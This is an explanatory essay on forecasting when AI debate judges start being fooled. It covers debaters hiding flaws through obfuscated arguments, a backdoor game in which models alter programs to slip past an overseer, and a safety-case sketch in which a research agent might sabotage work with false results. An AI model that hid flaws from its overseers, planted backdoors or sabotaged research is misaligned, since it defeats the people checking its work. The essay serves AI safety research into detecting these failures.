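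They acknowledge that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones people care about, and that researchers may identify a smooth alternative only after seeing the jump. They also acknowledge that new prompting or training methods can improve a model with little extra compute and without making it larger. The objection they find most compelling is that a certain level of coherent reasoning might produce very different capabilities all at once. Obfuscation seems very similar, because it requires a debater to keep a long false argument consistent. They expect such thresholds to matter little, because other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely progress in jumps.

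That answer is less convincing for debate error than for general capability. A breakthrough in one part of AI research has a limited effect on general capability because the other parts still hold it back. But a debater needs only one kind of argument that the opponent can't refute to win, and training can spread it to every debate where it works.

### Smooth ability, sudden error

Smooth growth in general ability therefore doesn't guarantee smooth growth in debate error. Suppose a dishonest debater can keep 30 steps consistent and its opponent can check 36. With each generation, the debater gains two steps, while the opponent's searching power doubles, which lets it check one more step. Under the rules of the toy case, the error rate stays at zero for the first six generations because the opponent can still check every step. In the seventh, the debater reaches 44 steps and the opponent 43,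 and the error rate is 50%. In the eighth, it is 75%.

Variation between questions would soften this, as it did in the table of thresholds. Shah and colleagues also say they can tolerate sudden improvements if they are "not too large", not too frequent and not too general. Obfuscation might not be too general at first, since a debater needs suitable material and some subjects probably offer more of it than others. If it first became possible in number theory, for example, developers could notice the failures there while debates about history still worked. But they would have to check each subject separately. If the judge's error rate rose from 10% to 60% in one of twenty equally common subjects, the overall rate would rise by only 2.5 percentage points.

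## What could be measured before errors start to rise?

In the toy case, the judge's error rate stays at zero up to 40 steps because the opponent finds every flaw. But each added step doubles the number of places the opponent has to search, and researchers could measure how close the opponent is to the limit of what it can search.

| Steps in the argument | Share of the opponent's search capacity needed | Judge error rate |
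|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 35 | 3% | 0% |
| 39 | 50% | 0% |
| 41 | 200% | 50% |

Someone who had tested only 10, 20 and 30 steps could have worked out from the search effort that the opponent would reach its limit at 40. In a real debate, the equivalent measure would be the number of attempts, or the amount of reasoning, an opponent needs to find a flaw the experimenters already know about. No debate study seems to have published a curve of this effort, but researchers have measured how well models hide and find flaws.

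### Hiding flaws and finding them

Obfuscated arguments become a bigger danger if models get better at hiding flaws faster than they get better at finding them. In an early attempt to measure both abilities, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained five models of different capability to summarise texts and criticise the summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Human raters found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries and more than 30% of the best model's, partly because the better models wrote better summaries. But even when raters had found a fault, critics were less likely to say something helpful about it if a more capable model had written the summary.

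In 2022, models' criticism improved faster than their summaries got harder to criticise, at least on texts that people could check in about ten minutes. When models criticised their own faulty summaries, the more capable ones gave helpful criticism more often. When human writers had deliberately hidden flaws, people found them 45% of the time with a model's help and 27% of the time without it. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and didn't know whether it would continue under reinforcement learning.

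In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 newer models solve problems and check one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. Errors in the answer keys might explain part of the drop, because a checker that rightly accepted a strong model's correct solution would be marked as having missed an error. They probably don't explain all of it, since a separate check also found fewer superficial errors in the stronger models' solutions.

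Harder problems instead led checkers to reject more of the correct solutions, but didn't consistently change how many wrong ones they caught. If the same holds for judges in a debate, harder questions and stronger debaters produce different kinds of wrong verdict, and a single error rate would mix them. But these checkers had no opponent to point out mistakes, so the results are about unaided judges.

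A curve showing how often models succeed at hiding flaws can also mislead, because it can rise even when the flaws are no harder to notice. In Engels and colleagues' backdoor game, a model had to alter a program so that it still passed its original tests, gave a wrong output on one chosen input, and didn't arouse the overseer's suspicion. More capable models won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those from less capable models. This differs from what Zhou's team found, perhaps because a backdoor is an odd addition to a sound program, whereas an honest mistake comes with reasoning that leads up to it. Experimenters should therefore record separately whether a flawed argument is coherent and whether the opponent finds the flaw.

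### Knowing that an answer is wrong but not why

A growing gap between the ability to recognise wrong answers and the ability to locate their flaws would be a more specific warning of obfuscation than a change in either ability alone.

Saunders's team measured something close to this. They had a model write two answers to the same question and compared two ways of choosing the better one. In one, the model rated the answers. In the other, it wrote a criticism of each, and people judged how serious the criticisms were. On summaries, the model's ratings led to better choices than its criticisms did, which suggests that its ratings reflected faults that its criticisms left out. This gap didn't change with scale. It does depend on the task, since the criticisms led to better choices on addition and on a set of reading questions.

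A model can also rate an answer accurately without knowing of any particular fault, for instance by recognising a careless writer's style. Zhou's checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared results, which can expose a wrong answer without locating the mistake. So the check that Elasky and colleagues recommend, whether the critic labels answers better than the judge does, could miss obfuscation entirely. The measure of judge quality that Kenton and colleagues tracked during training could miss it too. It fell as the judge was fooled, but didn't show whether the critic could have found the flaw.

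### Bringing out an ability early

Researchers can try to train an ability into weaker models before it appears on its own. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested whether this can predict when stronger models will have the ability without special training.

They used snapshots saved during the training of three OpenLLaMA models, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. With only a few examples in the prompt, the smallest model did little better than guessing on four benchmarks, while the larger two eventually did well. Snell's team fine-tuned snapshots of the smallest model on different amounts of data from each benchmark. Fine-tuned models started to improve at an earlier stage than prompted ones, and more data made the improvement start earlier still. The researchers described this with two formulas:

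accuracy = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

L is the model's loss (lower is better), and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. Accuracy stays at the floor B until the loss falls below E(D), then rises with slope A. The researchers fitted A, B, k, α and C to the results, then set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy starts to rise at a loss of 2.1 with 4,000 examples, 2.0 with 400 and 1.9 with 40. Each tenfold cut in data lowers that loss by 0.1, so with four examples in a prompt the ability should appear at a loss of 1.8. Someone whose best model has a loss of 1.85 could predict this before any model showed the ability from a prompt alone.

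Using only the smallest model, Snell and colleagues predicted the starting point to within 0.1 units of loss on all four benchmarks. They then removed the later snapshots to see how early they could have made the prediction. They succeeded with models that had used less training compute than the first model with the ability: up to 4.3 times less on MMLU, 3.9 times less on school maths problems, 2.3 times less on judging grammar and 1.9 times less on common-sense questions. On the maths problems, one prediction failed even though an earlier one, made with less data, had succeeded.

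That isn't much warning, because a developer who uses ten times as much compute for each new model could go from no sign of the ability to having it within one generation, although testing snapshots during training might help. For abilities that models already have, Snell and colleagues cite predictions 1,000 times ahead in compute. They also compared formulas for E(D) on the same four benchmarks they used to test the method, so new tasks would be a stricter test.

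### The same test for hidden flaws

To adapt this to debate, researchers could fine-tune a series of models on increasing numbers of arguments with well-hidden flaws. An equally capable opponent, trained to find flaws, would then search each new argument with a fixed amount of computing power. The researchers would record how often the opponent misses the flaw, find the level of general ability at which that rate starts to rise, and see how that level changes with the amount of fine-tuning. They would then check the prediction on larger models.

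Some of the methods needed for these measurements already exist. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write solutions with concealed errors while another model learned to diagnose them. These errors were harder for five other models to correct than errors from a version trained without an adversary. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) trained a single model both to corrupt reasoning and to recover from the corruption. Neither experiment was designed to predict when stronger models would start to hide flaws successfully.

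The researchers would also need to know that each argument has a flaw. *SPC* (2025) offers an automatic test, in which a model completes a solution several times from an original step and several times from an altered one. The alteration counts as an error if the model reaches the correct answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This test works only on problems with known answers, and it can count a confusing but correct step as an error.

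Snell et al. extrapolated towards almost no fine-tuning because they wanted to know when a model would show an ability from a prompt alone. This step may not suit debate, because developers who use debate for training will reward debaters for winning, which may teach them to hide flaws even if no one intends it. The capability level at which heavily fine-tuned models start to hide flaws successfully may therefore be the more relevant warning, and researchers could observe it directly. But a model that learns to plant one false step in a correct solution might still be unable to build the branching arguments that Barnes and Christiano described.

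### Testing a forecast on hidden data

Snell's team could tell how good their predictions were because they had set the larger models aside. Researchers could do the same with debate error. A test of this kind, called a backtest, might go as follows:

1. Choose measures of the capability gap and of question difficulty that don't depend on the judge's errors. Write down the candidate curves, including a flat line, and how large a miss counts as failure.
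2. Set aside every debate involving the strongest debaters, and every debate on the hardest questions. Hiding a random selection would test only whether the curve fills gaps in the data.
3. Fit each curve to the remaining debates, and use each one to predict the hidden error rates, with a margin of uncertainty.
4. Reveal the hidden results. Score the predictions separately for stronger debaters, for harder questions and for both at once, and compare them with the simple guess that nothing changes.
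5. Repeat with more data hidden, to find out how far ahead each curve works.

Here is an invented example with two curves fitted to the first three gaps:

| Capability gap | Measured error | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 200 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 300 (hidden) | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| 400 (hidden) | 38% | 28% | 29% |

Both curves predict error well 100 points ahead but fail 200 points ahead. They nearly agree at 400, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

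No debate study seems to have published a backtest like this. Engels and colleagues fitted their curves to results from all pairs of models, and their main text doesn't report holding any out for testing. Their data could support a rough backtest, but with 20 questions per dataset, the measured error rate for a single pairing is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

A successful backtest would be good evidence that a curve works over distances like those in the test, but it couldn't rule out a bend beyond the data. In the toy case, someone could fit the results up to 30 steps, correctly predict zero errors at 35 and 38, and still be wrong at 41. Backtesting the opponent's search effort as well would be more informative, because that effort changes over the whole range.

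### What a forecast can support in a safety case

A reliable forecast of judge error is not enough to decide whether to use a system. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and is then reset. The company trains it through debate before and during use.

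| Premise | What it needs | What a fitted trend could add |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has learned to play the debate game well | Evidence that it isn't avoiding strategies that would win | Very little |
| Playing well means being right almost always | Obfuscated arguments don't win, and human judgement has little systematic error | Evidence about human judgement |
| The agent stays honest during use | Continued training on new debates | A forecast to compare with new results |
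| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | A low error rate, and a setting in which harm takes many bad actions | An estimate of the error rate |

Buhl and colleagues want a proof for the claim that obfuscated arguments don't win. Trial debates with known answers would support the claim about human judgement, though the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check. A fitted trend could supplement those trials, but it can't replace the proof, because the trend could still change later.

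The last premise also refers to the agent's error rate, not the judge's. Random mistakes by the judge should mostly average out over training, but the agent can learn to exploit systematic ones. A forecast of the judge's total error rate doesn't separate the two kinds of mistake.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and needs 30 bad ones to sabotage a project. If each action has an independent 1% chance of being bad, the chance of sabotage is less than one in a million. At 3%, it is about 50%, so a forecast that is wrong by two percentage points could reverse a decision based on it. The average error rate can also mislead when errors are concentrated in a few runs. If the agent behaves perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and badly throughout the other one, its error rate is still 1%, but the chance of sabotage in any given run rises to 1%.

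The difference between low error and the absence of obfuscation also matters when debates are repeated. Buhl's team propose debating the final paper several times and using it only if it passes every time. If a false paper has an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, it passes all five only about 0.03% of the time. But if no opponent can find the flaw, the paper could pass all five as easily as one.

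They say that nobody can make a strong case of this kind with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that research on alignment safety cases pays too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life. For a forecast, managing hazards would mean deciding in advance which new results would make the developer stop relying on it.

### Small steps, and where trusted answers run out

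Instead of relying on one long extrapolation, a developer could extend the use of debate a little at a time. Before each extension, they would predict the error rate, measure it on new questions with trusted answers, and go ahead only if the prediction held. In the invented backtest, a developer who had measured gaps up to 200 points and trusted the straight line would start using debate at 400 points expecting 28% errors. A developer who tested at every 100 points would discover the 38% error rate before relying on those verdicts. (Nested oversight also uses small steps, but between judges and debaters.)

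This is clearly safer, although a small step in general capability could still be a large step in the ability to obfuscate. It also doesn't help much if a single wrong verdict could be catastrophic. Buhl's sketch depends on a setting where a few errors do limited damage, which gives developers a chance to find those errors and retrain the system.

The larger problem is that each check needs trusted answers. Experiments like those of Carro and colleagues typically use sandwiching, in which an expert supplies the reference answers for grading a judge who knows less. This stops working once the questions are too hard for the experts. Developers can go further in some subjects, because a computer can check a formal proof that no person could follow, and a research team can run an experiment after the debaters have argued about its result. Neither method works for many questions about strategy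 or long-term risk.

Experimenters could extend the measurements a little further by planting flaws. If they alter one step in a long argument, they know where the new flaw is even if they can't tell whether the original argument was sound. They can then measure how much effort an opponent needs to find such flaws as arguments get longer. But they can plant only the kinds of flaw they know how to make, and an opponent that finds all of those might still miss a kind of mistake nobody has thought of.
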